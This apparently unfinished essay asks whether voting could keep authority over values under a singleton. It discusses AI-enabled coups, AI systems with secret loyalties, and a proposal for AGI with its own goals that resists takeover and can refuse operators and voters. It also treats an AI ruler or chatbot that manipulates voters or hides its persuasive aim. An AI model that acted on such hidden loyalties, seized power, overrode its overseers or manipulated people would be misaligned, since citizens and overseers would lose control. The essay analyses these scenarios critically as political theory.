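# Whether Democratic Processes Keep Authority over Values after a Singleton Forms

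## What a singleton is and what authority over values means

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and nothing can dislodge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He used it to group together futures that otherwise have little in common, such as a world republic and a planet controlled by a machine. If such an order forms, its people may want a say in which values it serves. Whether voting or some other collective procedure could give them one depends on the kind of singleton and on whether "a say" means the right to settle a question or the power to do so. Voters can have either without the other.

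### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom gives the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Voters would hope to steer that control, but if they tried, a ruler could use the first power against them.

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were close enough to challenge it. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

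For Bostrom, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly machine far more intelligent than people, if nobody could thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. He also allows for a singleton with no government, such as a moral code that enforces itself by requiring its followers to favor one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can catch cheats, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. Or all advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values, in which case they would together count as one "agency" in his broad sense. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a singleton requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

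Voting fits poorly with those last two cases. A moral code has no office to count the ballots or carry out the result, and people who have fully converged have no basic disagreement left to vote on. The question of democratic control therefore matters mainly for the republic, the dictatorship and the machine.

The definition of a singleton requires one decision-maker at the top but leaves open who instructs it. Bostrom writes that a singleton could contain many kinds of people pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A singleton could also be a machine that guarantees security and little else, running so quietly in the background that its inhabitants would hardly notice it. His earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), mentions "many possible singleton constitutions".

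Current writing about AI often uses the word more narrowly than Bostrom does. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam uses "Singleton" to mean one ultra-powerful AI built by trustworthy people who happened to get there first. He contrasts it with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he draws on the history of the last century to argue that concentration of power is the greatest risk. This is a serious argument about how singletons would tend to turn out, but it doesn't show that a democratic singleton is a contradiction in terms. Reading Naam's definition into Bostrom's work would assume an answer to whether democratic processes can keep authority over values after a singleton forms.

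### Why anyone would want one, and whether one is coming

The case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers. Bostrom's first example is arms races. They cost a great deal even when no war follows, and no state can safely stop alone. Another example is a race to colonize space, which the economist Robin Hanson has modeled. The competitors use up the resources they are competing for. A singleton set up in advance could also keep one state or clique from using a technological lead to seize everything.

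His 2004 paper adds a stranger worry, that beings who do nothing but work and copy themselves could outcompete beings who spend some of their time on love, art and play. A country that subsidized the second kind would fall behind its rivals, but a singleton could afford the subsidy because it has no rivals.

However, if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, without the outside pressures that sometimes rescue a badly governed state. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

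The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question and judged it more likely true than not. He pointed to the long historical movement from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI that might help a single power take hold. He also noted that cryptography might have the opposite effect, because it makes strong central control harder.

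The historical trend is the weaker part of this argument, because political units could keep growing and still stop at three or four large blocs. Earlier forecasts don't inspire confidence either. Hanson's *Is World Government Inevitable?* (Overcoming Bias) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, back in barbarism, or under one government. None of these happened. Hanson still thought world government very likely in the long run. He also noted that it has had real popular support. In March 1951, 49% of Americans wanted to strengthen the United Nations into a world government with power over every nation's armed forces, and 36% did not.

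### The route through artificial intelligence

A singleton need not involve AI, but much of the recent argument does, and it leans on four terms.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though the exact threshold is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and tests for ten equally weighted abilities, from reasoning to long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is a poor standard because it is not general in any meaningful way. The political argument depends little on which paper is right.

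Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that is unbeatable only at chess doesn't qualify.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. Democratic control depends on it, because voters can steer a system only if the system acts on the instructions that result from their votes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the same point about governments, arguing that a state's whole strategy of racing to dominate the world through AI may be flawed because advanced systems will likely have goals of their own. Solving alignment would still leave open whose goals the system should pursue.

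A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the opposition, so capabilities that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. The holder of such an advantage could form a singleton, for instance by forcibly stopping every other AI program, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes. This is why some people think the first AGI project might become a world government.

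It is less clear how easily anyone could gain such a lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers had already debated that comparison in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Some argued that a few hundred men had defeated millions through better technology, while others credited smallpox and many local allies. In the same thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would command only a modest fraction of world output even after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. He accepted that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but doubted that slower progress would.

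### Control, legitimacy and knowing better

Suppose a singleton holds a world vote on how to divide the resources of space. The question is unusually open because nobody has yet assigned property rights over most of the cosmos. Voters can choose either an equal share for every living person or a reserve that nobody may touch for ten thousand years, and they choose equal shares. Did they have authority over the matter?

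Voters have effective control if the ships then go where the vote sent them. This kind of control doesn't require a fair vote. A regime could bar half of humanity from voting and lie to the rest about both plans, but program its ships to follow the count. That vote would still decide what happens to the galaxy, even though it had no other merit.

Legitimacy is the right to rule. Suppose everyone votes freely and equally on where to send a fleet of ships, after agreeing to be bound by the result, but the agency that owns the ships ignores the vote and sends them somewhere else. The agency made the decision even though the right to make it belonged to the voters. Philosophers make a similar distinction between legitimate and "de facto" authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) also breaks down the right to rule. A ruler might be justified in issuing and enforcing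 orders, might have the power to impose real duties on people, or might have both along with a claim that others not interfere.

Sociologists use "legitimacy" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people believe in it. A ruler who could manufacture that belief could make the regime legitimate in this sense, so for a singleton the moral sense is the one worth arguing about.

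People disagree about what would give a singleton the right to divide up space. One old answer is consent, including the tacit consent that people supposedly give by staying where they are. David Hume objected that someone carried aboard a ship does not consent to the captain's orders by not jumping into a stormy sea. The objection is stronger against a singleton, because people would have nowhere to go outside its rule.

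Joseph Raz offered a different test, under which an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A wise enough singleton might pass that test without holding a vote. Anna Stilz would consider a singleton illegitimate, however wise it was, unless its institutions in some way reflected its subjects' own judgments and priorities. Many philosophers would defend the claim that a singleton has no right to rule if it ignores the vote, but that claim needs an argument because it isn't true by definition.

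People are already having a version of this dispute about AI. In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* replies to such critics that the state is a service provider, and that aligned AIs in control might provide the service better. If the state is only a service provider, people lose nothing by losing control of it as long as the service stays good. But Wang wanted humans to end up with more agency, which good service alone doesn't give them.

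Epistemic authority is a claim to be believed or followed because one knows better. Suppose a panel of astronomers, economists and historians studies the two plans for a decade and shows that equal shares will lead to war while the reserve will not. Everyone then has good reason to believe the panel, even though it has no ships and nobody appointed it to decide anything.

The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone has the right to rule because they know best, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The economist Bryan Caplan answered him in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reply than "because there are more of us." This answer works against anyone who thinks numbers alone confer a right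 to rule, but it doesn't explain how knowledge would confer one.

A vote can have epistemic authority of its own. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes two options, one of them correct, and voters who judge independently and are each a little more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority among 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority among 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority among 101 is right about 16% of the time. Estlund thinks the obstacles to applying the theorem to real democracies are fatal. An obvious obstacle in the space vote is that voters who all heard the same broadcast are not independent. Applying the theorem also assumes there is a correct way to divide up space, which some of the voters would deny.

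Estlund's own view ties legitimacy to knowledge more loosely. He holds that a vote is legitimate only if the procedure does better than chance, but that the losing side has no duty to believe the majority got it right. A jury's verdict, for example, binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, but it would not if juries decided at random. Tossing a coin to choose between the two plans would be fair, but hardly anyone would accept the result as binding. Pure proceduralists require only that the procedure be fair.

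### When the voters decide

Voters might have a say when the singleton is founded, while it operates, or when someone proposes to change its basic rules. The first two correspond roughly to a distinction John Rawls drew in his reading of Locke, between the "originating consent" that sets up a political authority and the "joining consent" by which people continue to judge its performance.

At the founding, the space vote would be a vote on a charter. It could write equal shares into the basic law and decide who gets to vote on anything afterwards. Most of the people with the most at stake would not exist yet. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D suggest in *The Choice Transition* (2024) that this moment might matter so much because a force that deliberately steers the future might keep its influence forever if it ever gains enough.

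While the singleton operates, voters would decide things within the charter, such as which star system to open next or how heavily to tax mining there. None of these votes would change the rule of equal shares. A singleton could therefore hold elections every year and still leave its inhabitants with no say over its basic values. Conversely, a conqueror might found a singleton by force and later let the public rewrite the charter.

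A singleton's stability is most likely to conflict with its voters' wishes over revision. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a stable singleton would have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise, and he saw an advantage in its being able to intervene later to protect that constitution. But a large majority that wants to scrap equal shares also challenges the constitution, unless the constitution allows for that change.

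His proposal for governing across cosmic distances has the same gap. He suggests giving every colonizer the singleton sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. If the colonizers want to obey the laws as later voters amend them, those voters stay in charge, but if they want to obey the laws as they stood at launch, nobody born afterwards will have any say over what the colonizers do.

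## Why governments obey voters, and what a singleton changes

When a government loses an election, it usually hands over power to people who have no army. Some leaders do this because they believe they should. Others do it because they need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, many of whom would stop cooperating with a leader who ignored the result, and some of whom might help remove that leader. If a singleton's ruler needed none of these people, the ruler's own beliefs would be the only remaining reason to accept an election loss.

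### A simple model of obedience

Suppose a ruler has to decide whether to carry out the result of a vote. Ignoring it would bring the ruler a gain, G. But there is some chance, p, that people would remove the ruler for it, which would cost the ruler L. People would also withhold cooperation worth C, for example by striking or refusing to pay taxes. A ruler who cares about nothing else obeys if

pL + C > G

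In the space vote, the public chose equal shares for every living person. Suppose the ruler would rather keep the ships for a private project, and that keeping them is worth 50 (all numbers here are invented). If p is 0.3, L is 100 and C is 40, the ruler expects to lose 0.3 × 100 + 40 = 70 by ignoring the vote. That is more than 50, so the ruler obeys, though neither threat would have been enough alone.

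Now suppose that machines loyal only to the ruler do the work of the soldiers, officials and workers. The chance of removal falls to 0.01, and C is 0 because the public has no cooperation left to withhold. The ruler now loses 1 by ignoring the vote and still gains 50, so the ruler keeps the ships. The ruler would still obey any vote that was worth less than 1 to ignore, so elections could continue for centuries with voters deciding only the matters the ruler cared little about.

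This example assumes a ruler with no principles. A ruler who thought it wrong to ignore a vote would have a smaller G, perhaps a negative one, and might obey without any threat. So might a machine whose builders had successfully designed it to carry out votes. The threat must also depend on whether the ruler obeys the vote. Soldiers who would follow any order add nothing to p, and neither do people who would rebel whatever the ruler did. Enough people must also notice that the ruler ignored the vote and expect others to act on it.

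The most important assumption is that a singleton's ruler does not need people, and this doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition. A world republic could be impossible to overthrow and still have a president whom the legislature can dismiss. For that president, p might be as high as in any democracy today. The second set of numbers describes a singleton in which one person, a small group or a machine controls everything needed for fighting and production.

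### Democracy as a promise backed by the threat of revolt

In the nineteenth century, Western elites gave the vote to poorer people, even though those people were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites did so to prevent a revolution, and that no smaller concession would have prevented one.

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. The damage varies from year to year, so revolution is worth attempting only in some years. In those years the elite can offer to share its wealth, but the poor know it will stop sharing once the threat of revolution passes.

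Suppose, using invented numbers that fit their equations, that a poor family gets 100 a year if the elite shares nothing, 140 in a year when the elite shares as much as taxation can raise, and 125 in every year after a revolution. Each year's income counts for 90% as much as the previous year's. If revolution is a real threat in only one year out of five, an elite that shares only in dangerous years offers the equivalent of about 111 a year, so the poor would rather revolt and get 125. The elite can stop them only by giving them the vote, since they will then vote themselves 140 every year.

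If the threat arises in four years out of five, the same offer is worth about 133 a year, and the poor accept it without getting the vote. A public that is nearly always dangerous can therefore get welfare payments instead of political power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, created a welfare state.

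The history fits the theory reasonably well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

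But other theories fit the same events. The elites' values might have changed, one faction of the elite might have wanted new supporters, or the middle class might have forced the change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The explanation matters for a singleton because a ruler with nothing to fear has no reason to keep democracy if elites accepted it out of fear. If their values had changed instead, democracy could outlast the fear for as long as rulers held those values.

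This first model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, so it can't show what would happen to an existing democracy if the threat of revolt disappeared. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) drops that assumption. The elite can mount a coup, which destroys some of everyone's income while the turmoil lasts, and does so when it would lose less income than it would save in taxes. Coups destroy less income in recessions, when there is less to lose. They are also more tempting in very unequal countries, where the majority votes for higher taxes. Argentina, which made universal male suffrage effective in 1912, lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

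On this theory, democracy lasts where the people who could overthrow it would lose a lot by doing so. If machines kept the factories running and never went on strike, those people would have little to lose from a coup.

The same reasoning makes it hard for a singleton to promise that it will respect future votes. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), argue that the powerful cannot always commit to future policies unless they give up some of their power. In its background to the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) likewise argued that bad institutions persist because an elite that promises reform has an incentive to break its promise later. A singleton could break its promise at any time without punishment. To be believed, it would have to put some of its ships and weapons permanently beyond its own reach. Unlike any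 human elite so far, a machine might instead be able to let people inspect its goals and confirm that it wants to keep its word.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks this approach leaves out elections. A dictator with a median income would choose the same tax rate as the median voter, and if the threat of revolt can make a ruler hold elections, it isn't obvious why that threat can't make the ruler govern well without them. Fearon (2006) answers in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that elections help people act together.

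In his model, a ruler divides resources among citizens, each of whom sees only their own share. Protesting is costly and works only if enough people join in. Citizens who receive nothing can't tell how many others were cheated, so nobody protests and the ruler keeps everything. A fixed election date solves this problem because, if the ruler cancels the election or rigs it blatantly, everyone finds out at once and knows that everyone else has too. Election results also pool what voters know about how well the ruler has performed.

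In Fearon's account, elections work by raising p, and they can do so only if some number of protesters is enough to unseat the ruler. Under a singleton that no crowd could unseat, everyone would still know from a canceled election that the ruler had broken the rules, but they could do nothing about it.

### When rulers stop needing people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others today. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, which spreads power through society. The report identifies three ways AI could change that.

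Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. They could do this openly, since a head of state who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to want military systems that obey. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built them. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would give them better weapons, strategy and hacking than everyone trying to stop them. These risks compound, because someone with exclusive access to the best AI would find it easier to hide loyalties in other systems.

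Militaries might automate even if they understood the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will see AI as faster and potentially cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible. Yet human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and the paper raises the question of whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience humans are capable of. It suggests that each country might be wise to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. Partial automation could also be dangerous, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

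A coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton. But according to the report, rapid AI progress could give the leading country extreme dominance over the rest, in which case whoever seized that country might effectively seize the world.

Its safeguards are meant to keep anyone from getting into that position. Developers would write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications, the documents that state how their AI systems should behave. They would let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, secure their systems even against their own executives, and share access to the strongest capabilities among several parties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commanded enough of it to take over. They would also avoid merging AI development into one central project unless reducing other risks required it.

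A leader who was already gaining power could scrap many of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but replies that other powerful people would resist, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems right as long as other powerful people remain. The safeguards work largely by preserving independent suppliers, commanders and auditors, each of whom can refuse to cooperate. A singleton that already controlled all the suppliers could dismiss the auditors. The safeguards are therefore most useful before a singleton forms, when they can either prevent it from forming or ensure that it still has rivals inside it.

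### "By strong default"

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes the most sweeping version of the argument. It claims that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so democracy would survive only if that person allowed it.

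The essay imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the program decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centers, but it loses, and DARPA refuses Congress's order to hand over the system. It makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship built the system. Aligning the system doesn't help either, because an aligned system might be doing just what the head of the program wants.

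The essay allows two exceptions, one of which is slow progress. Democracy might survive if control of AI stayed widely distributed at every step and no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. But the best systems need expensive hardware, their developers have strong reasons not to share them, and wide access makes misuse easier. AI companies are also trying to get AI to improve itself, which would speed up progress.

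The other exception is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's civil liberties. Laws might require developers to train for this in a process that outsiders can audit, but the laws would have to take effect while developers were still too weak to defy them. The system would have to resist any later attempt to change this part of its goals, so a mistake in its definition of liberal democracy could be impossible to fix. Even a correct version would rule out any better form of government that people discovered later.

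Several readers thought the essay overstated its case, and one pointed out that the United States has had the atomic bomb for decades and is still a democracy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed it, didn't take over the country. But a bomb can't collect taxes, arrest dissidents or run a factory, so every president who controlled the bomb still needed millions of people to do those things. A superintelligence with enough robots could do all of them.

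A longer reply to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* on the EA Forum argues against it from the importance of cooperation. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable government, because running a society takes the cooperation of the people in it. A data center full of geniuses would also depend on its host country for energy and workers. This is a good argument about the first months or years of superintelligence. It gets weaker as machines take over power stations and supply chains, so a lot depends on how long that takes and on what voters do in the meantime.

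Another reader expected the government to notice what DARPA was doing and take control before it was too late. That is plausible, and the essay assumes that the government would probably have expropriated the system from a private company. But a government takeover only changes who controls the system. If the president alone controls it, Congress has no more power over it than before. The same reader, who isn't American, noted that more than 95% of the world's people would have no say in what happened next. They would be under foreign rule even if the superintelligence were under perfect democratic control in Washington.

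The strongest reply is that there may be many superintelligences. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing one another, and their systems might keep each other in check. People inside each organization might also leak, defect or sabotage a takeover, but only until AI replaced them. If this is right, "strong default" is the wrong description of where AI is heading. But this is an argument that no singleton will form, so it doesn't help voters who already live under one.

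### *Liberalism Forever*

The most developed case on the other side is *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. They argue that democratically governed market economies are the best way to run the far future, including a future with superintelligence and space colonies. They think people who predict a permanent AI dictatorship are repeating Marx's mistake. Marx identified real problems in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages, and concluded that the system was heading for crisis, but he did not foresee how institutions would respond, for example with the welfare state.

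Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for markets and democracy one at a time and ask whether each would still hold after radical change. They mostly conclude that it would. A narrower question is whether each would still hold after a singleton forms.

Goldstein and Salib begin with information. Prices reveal knowledge that people can't put into words, such as how much they would give up for a bigger house. Some of that knowledge may not exist until they have to choose. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could process information far better than Soviet planners did, but an AI planner would still have to get that information from people. This argument applies well to a singleton. A ruler who wanted to give people what they want would have good reason to keep markets, but one who didn't would have no use for the information.

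Under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A government that prefers a different efficient outcome can get it by first redistributing wealth and then letting markets operate. Under the same conditions, even a perfect AI planner could improve on markets only by being cheaper to run.

The conditions never hold exactly, but Goldstein and Salib expect several to come closer to holding. AI should make deals easier to negotiate and enforce, which would help people bargain over pollution and other side effects. People who expect to live for thousands of years would also have selfish reasons to look after the distant future.

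Monopoly is the harder case, because whoever reaches the resources of space first might keep them. Goldstein and Salib point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither of their companies dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to the people who value them most, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up companies that grow too powerful.

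They would dislike both options in the space vote, because billions of equal shares would be hard to assemble into anything useful and a reserve would leave the resources idle. They prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first.

All of this assumes that owners have to trade. Standard Oil couldn't send an army to seize its competitors' wells, and the US government was strong enough to break it up, but a singleton would face neither limit. An outcome can also be efficient when one ruler owns nearly everything, since giving anything to anyone else would make the ruler worse off. Redistribution would solve that problem, but the ruler would have to agree to it.

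The last argument for markets is that competition rewards innovation. Goldstein and Salib doubt that new ideas will run out, or that goods will ever become so plentiful that people no longer have to choose between them. A singleton could allow firms to compete because it wanted their inventions. Its subjects might then have no say over who owned the galaxy, even though they would have a great deal of choice in what they bought.

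The arguments for democracy bear more directly on authority over values. One is that democracy improves decisions by pooling voters' knowledge, but Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument will weaken as other ways of predicting the future improve.

Goldstein and Salib rely more on selectorate theory, which explains why democratic leaders provide public goods such as roads and education. A leader has to satisfy a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to stay in power. With $1 million to spend and ten generals to please, a leader can give each general $100,000. If the leader needs ten million voters instead, the same money comes to ten cents each, so spending it on a road or a vaccine wins more support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this incentive would stop working in the far future.

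AI bureaucrats and soldiers could free an autocrat from needing any human winning coalition, a possibility discussed on a Forethought podcast. Selectorate theory predicts how leaders treat the people they need, so it gives no reason to expect a leader who needs nobody to treat anyone well.

Goldstein and Salib also discuss Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and ask what would happen if the chance of revolution fell to zero. They aren't convinced that it would. New technology might give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, and leaders would then have more reason to fear the public. And if leaders used AI systems to suppress revolts, those systems might have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth.

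Either of these would be a reason to doubt that a ruler could keep a singleton together. The point about AI systems is less reassuring for people, though, because a leader who has to bargain with AI soldiers makes concessions to them.

Democracy also corrects errors. Voters who see that things are going badly can remove the government without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib argue that this will matter more when the range of possible futures is wider and dictators can live much longer. I think they are right, but this is a reason for people to want elections under a singleton. The ruler may not share it, since a dictator who expects to live longer has more to lose from an election.

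Finally, democracy helps groups with different values to compromise, and may lead to moral progress by making them argue with one another. Goldstein and Salib argue that people who isolate themselves to avoid unwelcome moral truths are at a disadvantage, since a visionary who retreats to the desert may die there, while those who keep talking to others spread their views. But isolation is a disadvantage only where there is competition, so a singleton's ruler could ignore unwelcome arguments forever without falling behind anyone.

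Most of their arguments about what markets and elections are good for would still hold under a singleton, but their arguments about why powerful people tolerate elections mostly would not.

Goldstein and Salib come closest to discussing singletons when they respond to the claim that AGI could preserve one set of values indefinitely. That claim assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. They reply that no such institution has ever existed, and they see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent such an institution from forming, and it isn't clear why people who valued these protections would agree to give them up.

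The outcome does depend on institutions as well as on technology. But a dominant institution could form without broad agreement, through the kind of coup that Forethought describes. Some people might also agree to such an institution because it could end arms races.

A good argument against founding a singleton by force for the sake of its values is that the attempt may fail. Suppose a well-meaning group could end democracy and steer society toward half of the best achievable value, but has only a 20% chance of success. If failure produces nothing, the plan is worth 10% of the best achievable value on average. A democracy that was certain to reach 45%, but could never reach half, would be much better.

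They make a similar complaint about plans to postpone irreversible decisions for centuries while humanity reflects on its values. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so someone would have to stop people from growing it.

### Who owns the machines

Governments could also stop obeying voters more slowly, without a coup. *Position* (2026) compares future governments to "rentier states", which get their money from oil and have little need for their citizens' work. If governments come to raise most of their money from AI, the paper argues, they will lose their incentive to look after people. It calls for a tax on AI to be in place before that happens.

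Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails. In the original theory, a rentier state's revenue has to come from abroad, and only a small part of the population helps to collect it. A state that taxed its citizens' AI systems would still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut the systems down, much as workers can withhold their labor. Norway's government is responsive despite the country's great oil wealth because it depends on elections and on private companies to extract the oil. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would expropriate it.

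In the obedience model, citizens who own the machines keep C above zero. Citizen ownership is probably the paper's best practical suggestion for preserving voters' power, and it could work in a world republic as well as in a single country. But it works only if the owners can actually turn the machines off. If the state can override them, or the AI company has a better army than the state does, ownership gives citizens about as little power as a vote the government ignores. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democracy might work very differently if the government owned one dominant AGI. That is the ownership arrangement most like a singleton, and their reply about taxes doesn't address it.

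Even a singleton that respected elections would have to decide who could vote. Copying an AI is cheap, so if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could run enough copies to win the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that only serve particular people, since those people already vote. AIs with preferences of their own might get a fixed share of the total vote, or face limits on how often they could reproduce. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution that ordinary majorities couldn't change.

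### AGI that nobody can command

The natural democratic response, to put aligned AGI under the control of elected leaders and limit by law what they may do with it, is weak if "aligned" has its usual meaning, that the AI always tries to do what its operators want. Such an AI would also help an operator who decided to break those laws, like an army that put the leader's wishes above the constitution. Other people would have to stop the leader while the AI helped the leader defeat them.

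The risk from misaligned AI should fall sharply once people learn how to align it, but aligned AI remains dangerous for as long as it exists. Even if the first operators are kind, power can corrupt them, and someone else will eventually take their place.

A more radical proposal is therefore to build AGI that is deliberately not aligned with any operator. It would support human welfare and respect human rights, but it would also have its own goals, including resisting takeover by any individual. People would live in a kind of symbiosis with it. The nearest existing comparisons are constitutional courts and universities; universities follow their own norms partly to keep powerful people from using them. Generations of citizens would develop the AGI together, and private companies could still own and profit from parts of it, as they do with electricity grids.

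The proposal's supporters admit that it is tentative, and some of its difficulties are severe. Trying to build an AI with its own goals might produce one whose goals are disastrous for people. Democracies would also have to decide whether to share the system with countries that don't respect human rights. Making it flexible enough for those countries to accept would weaken its protection of rights, but keeping it strict might lead them to build obedient AGI of their own.

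The main difficulty for voters is that an AI able to refuse a tyrant could also refuse them. Symbiosis is meant to lower G, so that the system has nothing to gain from ignoring a vote, but it doesn't restore the threat of removal or give people any cooperation to withhold. Lowering G would keep voters in charge only if the system wanted to carry out their decisions even when it disagreed with them, and could tell a majority changing its mind from a tyrant who had captured the majority.

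## Elections when the ruler can shape opinion

A ruler who can change what voters want has no reason to ignore their votes. Suppose polls before the space vote show 55% of the world in favor of equal shares and 45% in favor of the reserve, and the singleton prefers the reserve. It talks to people, without tampering with ballots or threatening anyone, and by polling day most of them want the reserve. The singleton then carries out the result exactly.

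Nobody in this story has a reason to revolt, so the threats that make rulers obey voters never arise. Election monitors would report a free campaign and an honest count. But if the singleton could have persuaded people to vote for either plan, its preference decided the outcome. A persuasive enough agent could do the same on any question, and could even talk people out of their property without breaking a law. Such an agent could obey every vote and still leave its people with no authority over values.

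The argument assumes that the singleton can push opinion in any direction, which may be false. People might be easier to persuade of conclusions they would endorse on reflection than of arbitrary ones. If so, even a very persuasive ruler would have to work partly with the voters' own values.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing and persuading voters both leave the decision with them. An astronomer informs them by telling them how much usable energy the reserve would contain. A campaigner for the reserve persuades them by giving reasons they can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgment, for example by lying, hiding the speaker's purpose or playing on a fear. A rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would stop working if the listener knew exactly what the speaker was doing.

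In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was instructed to hide its persuasive goal. With no label, the conversation moved people's support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the chatbot as AI made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because 98–99% of participants in every group already knew it was AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

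So about half of the influence depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was trying to do. The other half may still have relied on deception, since people who know that someone is trying to persuade them may be unable to tell which claims are false.

A singleton could also strongly influence voters without lying, by choosing which facts they hear. It could give every voter forty true facts about wars over property and none about rulers who raided a reserve they had promised not to touch. In a free country, a rival can supply the missing facts, but if one agent decides what everyone hears, true information can have much of the effect of manipulation.

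### What the experiments measured

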